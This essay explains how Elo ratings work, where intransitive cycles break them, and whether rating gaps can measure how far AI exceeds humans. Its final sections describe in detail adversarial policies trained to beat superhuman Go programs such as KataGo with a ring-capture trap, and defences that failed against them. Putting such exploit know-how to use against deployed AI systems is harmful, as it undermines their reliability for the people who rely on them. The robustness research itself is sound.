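# Can an Elo rating measure the gap between humans and AI?

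## How an Elo rating turns results into a number

The Elo rating system measures the relative strength of players in two-player games such as chess and Go. Each player has one number, the Elo rating, which rises after good results and falls after bad ones. The difference between two players' ratings, the rating gap, predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the system for American tournament chess around 1960. Chess federations worldwide now use it, and online game servers, football statisticians and AI developers use it or variants of it.

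Chess programs, known as engines, also have Elo ratings, and the best engines are rated far above the best humans. Writers on AI cite that gap as a measure of how far machines are ahead of people at chess. Some also use it to suggest how far a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, would be ahead of humanity. Whether the gap can support these claims depends on how Elo ratings are calculated.

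### From a rating gap to an expected score

The system predicts an average. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0; a player's expected score is then the average number of points per game over many games against the same opponent. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When two players have equal ratings, D is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is one half. For a player who is 400 rating points ahead, the power of ten is 0.1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That player is expected to score ten points for every point the weaker player scores. The odds are the ratio of E to 1 − E, and each further 400 rating points multiplies them by ten.

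| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds | Points for the weaker player in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 360 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 240 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 | 1 |

The Elo formula predicts a player's average score but not the split between wins, draws and losses, as Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) point out in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*. An expected score of 76% over a hundred games can mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

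One can also run the formula backwards, from results to a gap:

D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

Someone who scores 75 points in 100 games has odds of 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and multiplying it by 400 gives a rating gap of 191 points. A rating gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, scaled so that every factor of ten in the odds adds 400 points. A perfect score makes the odds infinite, so Elo (1978) warned in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* that it gives no determinate rating. The international chess federation uses a notional gap of 800 points instead.

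### How a game moves a rating

After a game, the system compares the player's actual score S with the expected score E and shifts the rating by a fraction of the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

The factor K determines how much one game changes a rating. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) sets K at 40 for newcomers and most players under 18, 20 for other players below 2,400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2,400.

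Suppose Ada, rated 1,900, plays Max, rated 2,100, and K is 20 for both. For Ada, D is −200, so the power of ten is 10^0.5, or 3.16, and E is 1/4.16, or 0.24. If she wins, she gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or 15.2 points, and rises to about 1,915. Max loses the same 15.2 points and drops to about 2,085. A draw earns her 5.2 points, because half a point is more than her expected score of 0.24. A loss lowers her rating by 4.8 points.

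So Ada risks 4.8 points to gain 15.2, the same ratio as the two players' chances. If she really does average 0.24 against Max, her gains and losses cancel over time and her rating stays where it is. If she is better than her rating, it rises. Suppose she averages 0.36 against players rated 2,100. She then gains about 20 × (0.36 − 0.24), or 2.4 points, per game at first, and her gains shrink as her rating approaches 2,000, where the formula gives the 0.36 she has been scoring. Elo called this a "hunting system". The adjustment can be slow. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* estimates that a rating takes about 75 games to turn over when K is 10, and about 30 when K is 25.

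An Elo rating depends only on who played whom and how each game ended. The moves themselves don't affect it, so a brilliant win counts the same as a win from a losing position after the opponent's one blunder.

Official chess also handles big rating gaps more crudely than the formula does. FIDE takes the expected score from a table, which gives the stronger player 1.0 for any gap above 735 points. For players rated below 2,650, FIDE counts any gap above 400 points as 400.

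### Only differences count

Both formulas depend only on the rating gap D, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction or any later gain or loss. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale. American players were already used to classes 200 points wide and to 2,000 as the mark of a strong club player, and Elo kept both because people liked them. He called the numbers "entirely arbitrary" and added that only differences have real significance.

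A player rated 2,800 is therefore not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400. The choice of scale is also a convention. Elo worked out what a few ratings would be on a scale where the ratio of two numbers gives the odds directly. A novice with 1,000 points stays at 1,000, an expert with 2,000 becomes 316,200, and a world champion with 2,700 becomes 17,780,000. Elo remarked that most chess players would not find this scale flattering. The two scales hold the same information, but the gaps look much larger on the second.

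If every player improves by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same and no rating changes. Something close to this seems to have happened in chess after September 2020, when a much stronger version of the free engine Stockfish came out, using a neural network to evaluate positions. Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.9 million tournament games from March 2015 to November 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24% to about 28%, and it rose even when the same two players met again with the same colours. Strong players draw more often than weak ones, so the games had come to resemble games between stronger players. Based on draws, a rating of 2,000 after the change was equivalent to a rating of 2,144 before it. Yet the median rating fell from 1,951 to 1,928.

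Draws are indirect evidence of better play, and the data contain neither the moves nor any record of who studied with an engine, so the cause is inferred. Weaker players also seem to have improved somewhat more than stronger ones. But anyone who looked only at the ratings would have seen almost no sign of the improvement. Ben-Moshe and Genesove note that in Go, where draws hardly occur, a shared improvement may not show up in the results at all. Researchers detected one there by checking professionals' moves against an engine.

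Elo was more modest about his ratings than many who use them. In a passage reprinted in ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo*, he wrote that they are "merely a comparison of performances, no more and no less". He compared rating a player to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a yardstick swaying on a rope in the wind.

### Where the formula comes from

The mathematics is older than Elo's system. It belongs to the statistics of paired comparisons, in which one knows only which of two things came out ahead, many times over, and wants a strength for each. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the standard model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 with chess in mind. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it bears their names. In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor i has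 a positive strength π_i, and the probability that i beats j is

p = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a competitor of strength π_i beats one of strength π_j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j), so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π_i gives 1 / (1 + π_j/π_i). If a competitor's rating is defined as 400 × log10(π), and D is i's rating minus j's, then π_j/π_i equals 10^(−D/400) and the expression is Elo's formula. The main practical difference is that statisticians usually fit the Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results at once, while Elo's rule updates the ratings game by game.

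Hamilton and colleagues collect many derivations of this fraction. The simplest, which I. J. Good gave in 1955, assumes that strength is a single quantity and that odds multiply, so if A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has 3 to 1 against C, then A must have 6 to 1 against C. Only the Bradley–Terry form satisfies both assumptions. Statisticians have since applied the model to wine tasting, animal behaviour, journal citations and the training of language models.

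In 1959 the US Chess Federation put Elo, a physicist, in charge of a committee to review its ratings. He showed that under the formula then in use, a strong player could lose points even with a perfect score. He replaced it with a model in which each player's performances vary around an average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. If their averages are 200 points apart, the weaker player therefore outperforms the stronger one 24% of the time.

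The formula with the power of ten uses the logistic curve, which differs slightly from Elo's bell curve. Elo noticed that at a gap of 200 points, his bell curve gives odds of 3.170 to 1, which happens to be close to the square root of ten, 3.162. The formula uses 400 because if 200 points multiply the odds by √10, then 400 points multiply them by 10.

The two curves are almost the same for the rating gaps that occur in ordinary tournaments, but they differ at larger gaps. At 600 points, Elo's own table gives the stronger player odds of about 58 to 1 under the bell curve and about 31 to 1 under the logistic. At 800 points, the odds are more than 400 to 1 under the bell curve and 100 to 1 under the logistic. Elo leaned towards the logistic for large gaps, but he wrote that there were too few reliable games between players so far apart to settle the matter. The "100 to 1" in the table above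 therefore depends partly on the choice of curve. More generally, *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* calls it a "crucial assumption" of the system that the formula gives the true probabilities, and the ratings do not prove that it does.

The US federation adopted the new system in 1960, and FIDE followed in 1970. FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo* partly credits the system's smooth running to the pocket calculator, which appeared that same year. Elo set out the whole method in his 1978 book.

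### One scale for humans and machines

Elo ratings appeal to people who compare humans with AI because most talk about machine intelligence has no units, while a rating is a number with a formula that turns it into a forecast. Anyone can check that forecast by playing the games. An engine can have a rating as readily as a person can, because the formula uses only results. Language models can have one too. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes chess tournaments between language models, with Elo ratings as the overall measure of performance.

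Several writers have placed human players and chess programs on a single Elo scale. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, an article for the research group AI Impacts, put beginners at about 800 points, Magnus Carlsen at a human record of 2,882, and the best program of July 2020 at 3,558. She concluded that there had been room above the best humans for at least 14 years of further progress. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, used a similar scale, with engines above 3,600 at the top, and wrote that for an ordinary person, playing one is like playing against God.

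The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3,700, 818 points above Carlsen's record, and interprets the gap as theoretical odds of 100 to 1 (the formula gives 111 to 1). Its author does not think that Stockfish understands chess better than all humans in all situations. The essay argues that AI could likewise beat humanity in a fight for control of the future without being better at everything.

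Anyone who reads a gap in this way takes several things for granted. Transitivity and additivity are built into the formula itself, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, point out; the other assumptions enter when people apply the number to machines and then to intelligence in general. The full list is:

1. Transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, so that there are no cycles as in rock-paper-scissors.
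2. Additivity: the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C equals the gap between A and C, in log-odds.
3. A shared pool: enough games connect humans and machines, directly or through common opponents, to put their ratings on one scale.
4. A meaningful size of gap: the number of points between two players tells how much better one of them is, at the top of the scale as well as in the middle.
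5. One number for many skills: a single rating can stand for all the separate abilities that a player, or a mind, brings to a contest.

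## Transitivity: whether the stronger player beats everyone below

A ranking from best to worst makes sense only if strength is transitive, the first assumption listed above. In that assumption, "usually beats" means having an expected score above one half. Without transitivity, three players can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is such a cycle, so no order of the three moves fits all the results. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) points out that the more of these cycles a set of results contains, the less accurately any single ranking summarizes it.

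An Elo system will produce ratings for such players anyway. Suppose three players called Rock, Paper and Scissors each win three games in four against the player they would beat in the children's game. If all three meet equally often, each scores 50% overall and they end up with equal ratings, so the formula wrongly forecasts an even game for every pairing. Now suppose Rock and Paper never meet. A 75% score corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so Rock ends up 191 points above Scissors, and Scissors 191 above Paper. Rock is then 382 points above Paper, and the formula forecasts that Rock would score 90% against Paper, when the true figure is 25%. If a different pairing is left out, a different player gets the highest rating.

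Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that whenever the true log-odds fail to add up as the formula requires, which includes every case with a cycle, at least two schedules of who plays whom lead to different final ratings. They also proved that any fixed schedule that connects all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected gains and losses cancel. So the ratings look orderly even when the order depends on the schedule. Simple averages have the same weakness. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) shows that changing how many of each are in the field can put rock, paper or scissors first.

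### A defence of the single number

Nobody doubts that cycles are possible, but people disagree about whether they matter in a game like chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, took up the question in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a dialogue that later turns to AI. In it, Mr. Humman considers himself a top-tier chess player, although his small town's champion, Mr. Neumann, kept beating him until Humman stopped playing him. When an International Master, Mr. Assi, visits, Humman puts his own chances at 40%. Tessa looks up the title on her phone and finds that it requires a rating of 2,400. Humman would have to be rated about 2,330 for his estimate to be right.

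Humman replies that no number can summarise his style. Some players are better at forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, while others are better at building solid pawn positions or know one opening thoroughly. He thinks everyone in the top tier is stronger at some things and weaker at others, so nobody is simply better. After losing to Assi, he suggests that they form a team so that each can cover the other's weaknesses.

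Tessa answers that Elo ratings don't need a number inside anyone's head, as long as results between clearly unequal players are "mostly transitive most of the time". Knowing that A beats B and B beats C then helps to forecast A against C. She says results didn't have to follow this pattern, but they do. Humman objects that he recently lost to a man he usually beats, after a bad night's sleep. Tessa replies that bad sleep is one of the reasons he wins 75% of those games and not all of them.

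She also tries to explain why the ratings work. In her account, Neumann's move would probably be better than Humman's in about nine in ten of all possible chess positions, and Humman's would probably be better in a few. Over the positions that come up when the two men play, the differences in move quality add up to a large advantage for Neumann, which is the rating gap.

Some arithmetic shows how well the arrows must line up for this to work. If A's move is better than B's in 90% of positions, and B's is better than C's in 90%, the exceptions cover at most 20% between them. A's move is then better than C's in at least 80% of positions. If both figures are 60%, the guarantee drops to 20%, and a cycle becomes possible. Three skills and three players are enough:

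| Skill | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | Anna | Ben | Cleo |
| Tactics | Ben | Cleo | Anna |
| Endgames | Cleo | Anna | Ben |

Anna is better than Ben at openings and endgames, Ben is better than Cleo at openings and tactics, and Cleo is better than Anna at tactics and endgames. If the player who is better at two of the three skills usually wins, they form a cycle. The Condorcet paradox in elections has the same pattern, with voters in place of skills. So Humman describes something that can happen between players of similar strength, but he wrongly applies it to a man who is better than he is at nearly every part of the game.

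### Whether a move can be good against everyone

The arrows assume that one move is better than another regardless of the opponent. A reader objected in the comments on the dialogue that, in some position, a certain knight move might be good against positional players, who build up long-term advantages, but bad against tactical players, who look for immediate combinations. Then one couldn't draw the arrow without knowing the opponent, and players could again beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The reader agreed that Elo ratings mean something in practice and called only the explanation bogus. Another commenter replied that the knight move would then simply be bad, and so would playing positionally after it.

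Game theory supports the reply, up to a point. Chess is finite and one side's gain is the other's loss, so the minimax theorem guarantees a strategy (a complete rule for how to play) that at least breaks even over both colours against any opponent. Another commenter preferred a simpler result, Zermelo's theorem, which can be proved by working backwards from the final positions. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. Every chess position therefore has one of these three values under perfect play, and every move either keeps that value or worsens it.

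But even when a game has an unbeatable strategy, weaker strategies can still form cycles. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, a bomb that beats the other three, playing the bomb every time would be unbeatable, but rock, paper and scissors would still beat each other in a circle.

Three values are also too few to rank the moves of players who make mistakes, as the blogger apriiori argued when continuing the dialogue in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*. Elite players study their next opponent's openings and may choose a line that an engine rates 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) below the best one if they expect the opponent to be unprepared for it. In fast games, some will give up half a pawn or more for a complicated position that they expect to handle better. Even a move that loses against perfect play can be the better practical choice, for instance when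 the winning alternative is a queen sacrifice that must be followed by a long series of exact moves. apriiori guesses that such cases are exceptions in high-level play, though not extremely rare, and accepts that Elo ratings work most of the time.

Chess contains cycles even under perfect play, if one compares halves of positions. *Intransitively winning chess players' positions* (Poddiakov, 2022) presents four set-ups, two of White's pieces and two of Black's. White's A beats Black's B, B beats White's C, C beats Black's D, and D beats A. Poddiakov adds that this "hardly matters for practical play", since the positions are artificial and he had to put the halves together by hand. But the example shows that no list of numbers can rank the four set-ups, even though every whole position has a definite value by Zermelo's theorem.

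So theory is consistent with both Tessa's view and her critics'. Perfect play exists, but cycles are possible below it, and how many there are at each level of strength depends on the game.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) proposes that the strategies in games people enjoy playing form a shape like a spinning top, widest somewhere in the middle and narrow at both ends. Height represents strength, so higher strategies generally beat lower ones, and width represents the cycles among strategies of about the same strength.

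"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" derives the shape from what keeps people interested in a game. Players want practice to be rewarded with wins against less experienced opponents, which gives the top its height. They also want a variety of styles that work against some opponents and fail against others, which gives it width. The upper end narrows because there is less room for different styles as play approaches perfection. The lower end narrows because few strategies lose to everything else, and losing that consistently takes skill.

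Czarnecki and colleagues proved part of the hypothesis by showing that games such as Go contain enormous cycles. Their proof treats the opening moves as a code. It takes any table of who is supposed to beat whom and gives each strategy in the table a number. Each strategy begins with moves that spell out its own number, and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result in the table, and whichever is supposed to lose lets the other win. This works as long as a win and a loss are both still possible after the exchange. If each side can send n bits of information while both outcomes are still possible, the game contains every possible pattern of wins, draws and losses among 2^n strategies (rounded down to a whole number).

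In Tic-Tac-Toe, each player can send the other 5.58 bits of information through their moves, and 2^5.58 is a little under 48. So for any 47-by-47 table of wins, draws and losses, even one full of cycles, some set of 47 Tic-Tac-Toe strategies produces it.

Players can encode far more information in a game of Go. If the board is split into two halves of 180 points, with the centre point left over, and each player fills one half, the order in which a player places the 180 stones can carry about 1,000 bits. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either resigns or plays in the centre and goes on to win, depending on which result the table requires. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, which is more than 10^100. In video games such as StarCraft, where players can signal with tiny movements, the same method gives at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

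Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody plays like this. The strategies in these cycles aren't designed to win, and half of the construction consists of losing on purpose. The theorem proves that the spinning top is very wide somewhere, but not that it narrows towards the upper end, which is what matters for comparing strong players.

They offer a hint about the narrowing from Tic-Tac-Toe, where they repeated the calculation for strategies that look a certain number of moves ahead. The further ahead the strategies look, the shorter the cycles the code can guarantee. But the code gives only a minimum, and a falling minimum is weak evidence that cycles become rarer. Testing that requires playing games and counting the cycles.

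### What nine games showed

To measure width, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering, named after the Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game of this kind, an equilibrium is a mix of strategies that no single strategy beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors, it is one third of each. The first cluster contains every strategy in the equilibrium mix of the full set. The second contains every strategy in the equilibrium mix of those that remain, and so on until none are left. The first cluster has one member if a single strategy beats all the others, and forty if the equilibrium mixes forty strategies.

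Czarnecki and colleagues proved that each cluster, taken as a group, does at least as well as any later one. But an individual member of a later cluster can still beat a member of an earlier one. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option that lost to rock and scissors but beat paper, the equilibrium would still be one third each of rock, paper and scissors. The new option would lose to that mix on average, so it would be alone in the second cluster, even though it beats paper.

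They then measured nine games. Eight were small: Tic-Tac-Toe and a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3-by-3 board, and Go and Quoridor on boards of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. Even Tic-Tac-Toe has up to about 10^567 strategies, so they had to sample. They set up 2,000 simple programs that searched to different depths and filled the gaps with different random choices, including some that tried to lose. Every pair of programs played two games, each moving first once. After they removed duplicates, an average of about 1,000 programs per game remained.

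The clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends, as the hypothesis predicts. On the 3-by-3 Go board, even the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy.

The ninth game was StarCraft II, with 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar. Their results also formed a spinning top, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn that this shape reflects AlphaStar's training and may not reflect StarCraft itself. The training kept producing new agents to beat all the earlier ones, so the earliest agents lose to nearly all the others, much like agents designed to lose.

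In some games, the clusters grow towards the top. One is Blotto, in which each player secretly divides a number of units over several fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so good players must keep mixing strategies, and better players must mix more of them. Czarnecki and colleagues regard Blotto as a game made for theorists, but it still shows that greater skill does not remove cycles in every contest.

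The nine games did not include chess or Go on a full board. The small boards also make a narrow upper end easy to reach. Tic-Tac-Toe lasts at most nine moves, so a program that looks nine moves ahead can search to the end of the game and play perfectly.

### Cycles in human games

Evidence about full-size chess comes from human games. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed more than a billion of them from two free online servers, Lichess and FICS. They sorted the players into bins by rating and calculated how each bin scored against every other bin. Treating each bin as one strategy, they computed the Nash clusters and counted the cycles of three. The result again looked like a spinning top, with cycles most common at ratings of around 1,300 to 1,700. They also found that players improve more slowly at ratings where cycles are common, though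 they did not follow individuals from their first games.

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the same approach on more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They too found most of the cycles in the middle of the rating range.

Both studies had pairs of bins with no games between them, and both filled these gaps with the result that the Elo formula predicts. Sanjaya and colleagues mention the technical drawback that Lichess uses a slightly different rating system. A larger drawback is that the Elo formula is transitive by construction, so three pairings filled in this way can never form a cycle. Gaps are most likely at the very top and bottom, where players are scarce, and between players who are far apart in rating and seldom meet. Some of the narrowing at the ends may therefore come from the formula that the studies were meant to test.

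Grouping players into rating bins can also hide real cycles between people and create false ones between bins. If Anna, Ben and Cleo from the table above were all rated 1,600, they would fall into the same bin, and the study would average over their cycle without recording it. It can only detect cycles between bins, such as the 1,500s, the 1,550s and the 1,600s. Bins that close in strength score near 50% against each other, so a little chance variation can turn a narrow win into a narrow loss and produce a cycle that isn't real.

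*Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) looks at individual tennis players instead. For two players who are about to meet, it counts the common opponents who complete a cycle with them. In each pair, the player who has won more of their earlier matches counts as beating the other. Before Maria Sakkari and Aryna Sabalenka met in Abu Dhabi in 2021, their records contained at least two such cycles.

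But many pairs of players have little or no record against each other. In 58.2% of the matches used for testing, the two players had never met before, and the basic count accepts a single earlier match per pair. If three equally good players each play the other two once, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a quarter of such trios would look like rock-paper-scissors through luck alone.

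Li and colleagues report a cycle among three successive versions of a Xiangqi program that had learned by playing against itself. The first beat the second with a probability of 0.62, the second beat the third with 0.54, and the third beat the first with 0.63, if their figures are read in the only way that produces the cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, two equal players could easily produce a score of 54% by chance, so the second version may not be stronger than the third. The other two results are harder to attribute to chance. Even if the second and third versions are evenly matched, the second clearly loses to the first and the third clearly beats it, and no set of Elo ratings can reproduce that.

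### Players far apart in strength

If the spinning top is roughly right, cycles are mostly a matter between neighbours. Czarnecki and colleagues show why in a simple model where the result of strategy i against strategy j is

f(i, j) = S_i − S_j + ½(W_ij − W_ji)

S is a strategy's general strength, and the W terms are random effects of the particular match-up, or style. A positive result is a win for i. If every W is between −α/2 and α/2, style can shift a result by at most α/2, so a strategy that leads by more than that in strength always wins. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, under this bound, the strengths within one Nash cluster differ by at most α. In the model, a weaker strategy can beat a much stronger one only if the style effect is at least as large as the gap in strength.

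This fits the case of Humman and Assi. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that for two players picked at random, the difference in strength usually outweighs any difference in style. Style starts to matter among players selected for similar strength, such as those in one rating bracket. Elite tournaments select even more strictly, so the commenter expected more cycles among the very best humans, where different people lead at slow chess, at fast chess and at chess with shuffled starting positions. This is compatible with the narrow upper end, because there may be fewer cycles near perfect play and the best humans may be far from it.

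Ordinary differences of style are therefore very unlikely to reverse the result between a human champion and an engine 800 points ahead. But this conclusion depends on the bound on style effects, which is an assumption of the model that neither the theorem nor the human games establish for a full-size game. Width is also a count of strategies, and a single strategy with an unusually large effect can be enough to beat a much stronger player.

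A player at the narrow tip of the spinning top couldn't be exploited even that way, because it would play perfectly. The best engines are far above the best humans, but that doesn't place them at the tip, because a rating gap measures the distance to other players, not to perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues sketched where well-known AI systems might lie on the top, but they based the sketch on the assumption that these systems were about as good as possible.

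Researchers who tested strong programs for imperfect play have found it. Li and colleagues built a stronger Xiangqi program, JiangJun, which won 99.41% of its games against human players. They then trained opponents solely to beat a particular program. These opponents won 25.53% of their games against a standard self-taught program and 8.41% against JiangJun. The second figure is many times the human players' win rate against JiangJun, and Li and colleagues treat it as a measure of how far JiangJun is from optimal play. For chess, apriiori suspects that a person could in principle memorise a winning line against any engine that always responds the same way, and that today's engines are far from good enough to draw against perfect play. This is a guess, as apriiori says, because nobody can compute the answer outside the endgame.

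The way AI systems learn is another reason for caution. Training typically looks for an agent that beats a given set of opponents, and Czarnecki and colleagues note that such an agent may still be easy to exploit. Human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that cycles may therefore be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people. The clearest example came later, in Go, where a superhuman program loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

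## Weak spots: how a superhuman program can lose to a weak opponent

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to people who are new to Go.

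In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

The adversary usually starts badly. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary then placed a small group that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even someone with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In most such games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until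 shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

KataGo plays better when it searches more, and it measures search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. More search makes the trap less reliable but does not remove it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's score | Rating gap in the adversary's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | none can be calculated |
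| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 164 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits; ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find the saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

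### The adversary against amateurs

One member of the team, a Go novice, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

These games may slightly understate the adversary's strength, because it planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would have helped much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

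People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the same strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board at the start. With a nine-stone advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

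Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other players have since used the trap against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those win rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs.

### Why no ratings fit

The adversary, KataGo and an amateur form a cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo means odds of 36 to 1, or a rating gap of 623 points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at 512 visits more than 600 points above the top human, so at 4,096 visits it must be more than 600 points above an amateur. The amateur must also be rated above the adversary.

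If A, K and M are the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and the amateur, then simple algebra requires

(A − K) + (K − M) + (M − A) = 0

But the results require the first gap to be 623, the second to be more than 600 and the third to be positive. These add up to more than 1,200, so no three ratings can fit the results. The estimate of 600 comes from a chain of comparisons between programs that itself assumes transitivity, but its exact size doesn't matter, because three positive gaps can't add up to zero.

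An Elo system would still produce ratings for KataGo, the amateur and the adversary, as it would for Rock, Paper and Scissors. Suppose the three players met equally often, KataGo always beat the amateur, and the amateur always beat the adversary. The best-fitting ratings would lie within 13 points of one another, although all three pairings are extremely one-sided.

The adversary's rating also depends on whom it plays. KataGo at 512 visits has an estimated rating of 4,500, on a scale where the top human had 3,845, so the adversary's score against KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it above 5,100. Its few wins against ELF OpenGo, which has an estimated rating of at least 4,395, would put it at about 3,800, close to the best human. Tony Wang, the first author, calculated more cautiously in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a 3.5% score against the human world number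 one would correspond to a rating of about 3,245. That rating is in the world's top 250, but Wang beats the adversary and describes himself as a weak amateur.

In the spinning top model, the adversary is a strategy near the bottom that exploits one particular opponent well enough to overcome the gap in general strength between them.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo learns by playing against itself. In December 2022 its creator, David Wu, had a small share of these practice games, at first 0.08%, start from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network trained this way won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary, using only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trap to score 47% against the same network at 4,096 visits.

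Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two more defences. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which a KataGo network learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat the network. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

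| Defended program | Adversary's score at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because some adversaries had much more training than others. Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 9% as much computing power as training KataGo, and training the one in the third row took 26%. All the adversaries in the table won with some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trap, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. The adversary that used it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

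The vision transformer tested Wu's explanation for the weakness. Wu suspected that a convolutional network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the total could go round and include the same liberties again, so the network would judge a doomed group safe. But the vision transformer, which plays at the level of the best humans when it searches enough, fell into the same trap. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that none of them would aim for. The network's design may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a network that combines both designs fell into the trap less often than a purely convolutional one, in 720 games each.

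It is easy to defend against a known version of the trap but hard to prepare for a new one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu points out that fights around a ring come in an enormous number of kinds, which differ in ring size, among other things. An adversary needs only one kind that works. The variations look nearly the same to a human, and the answer is usually to capture the small group inside the ring.

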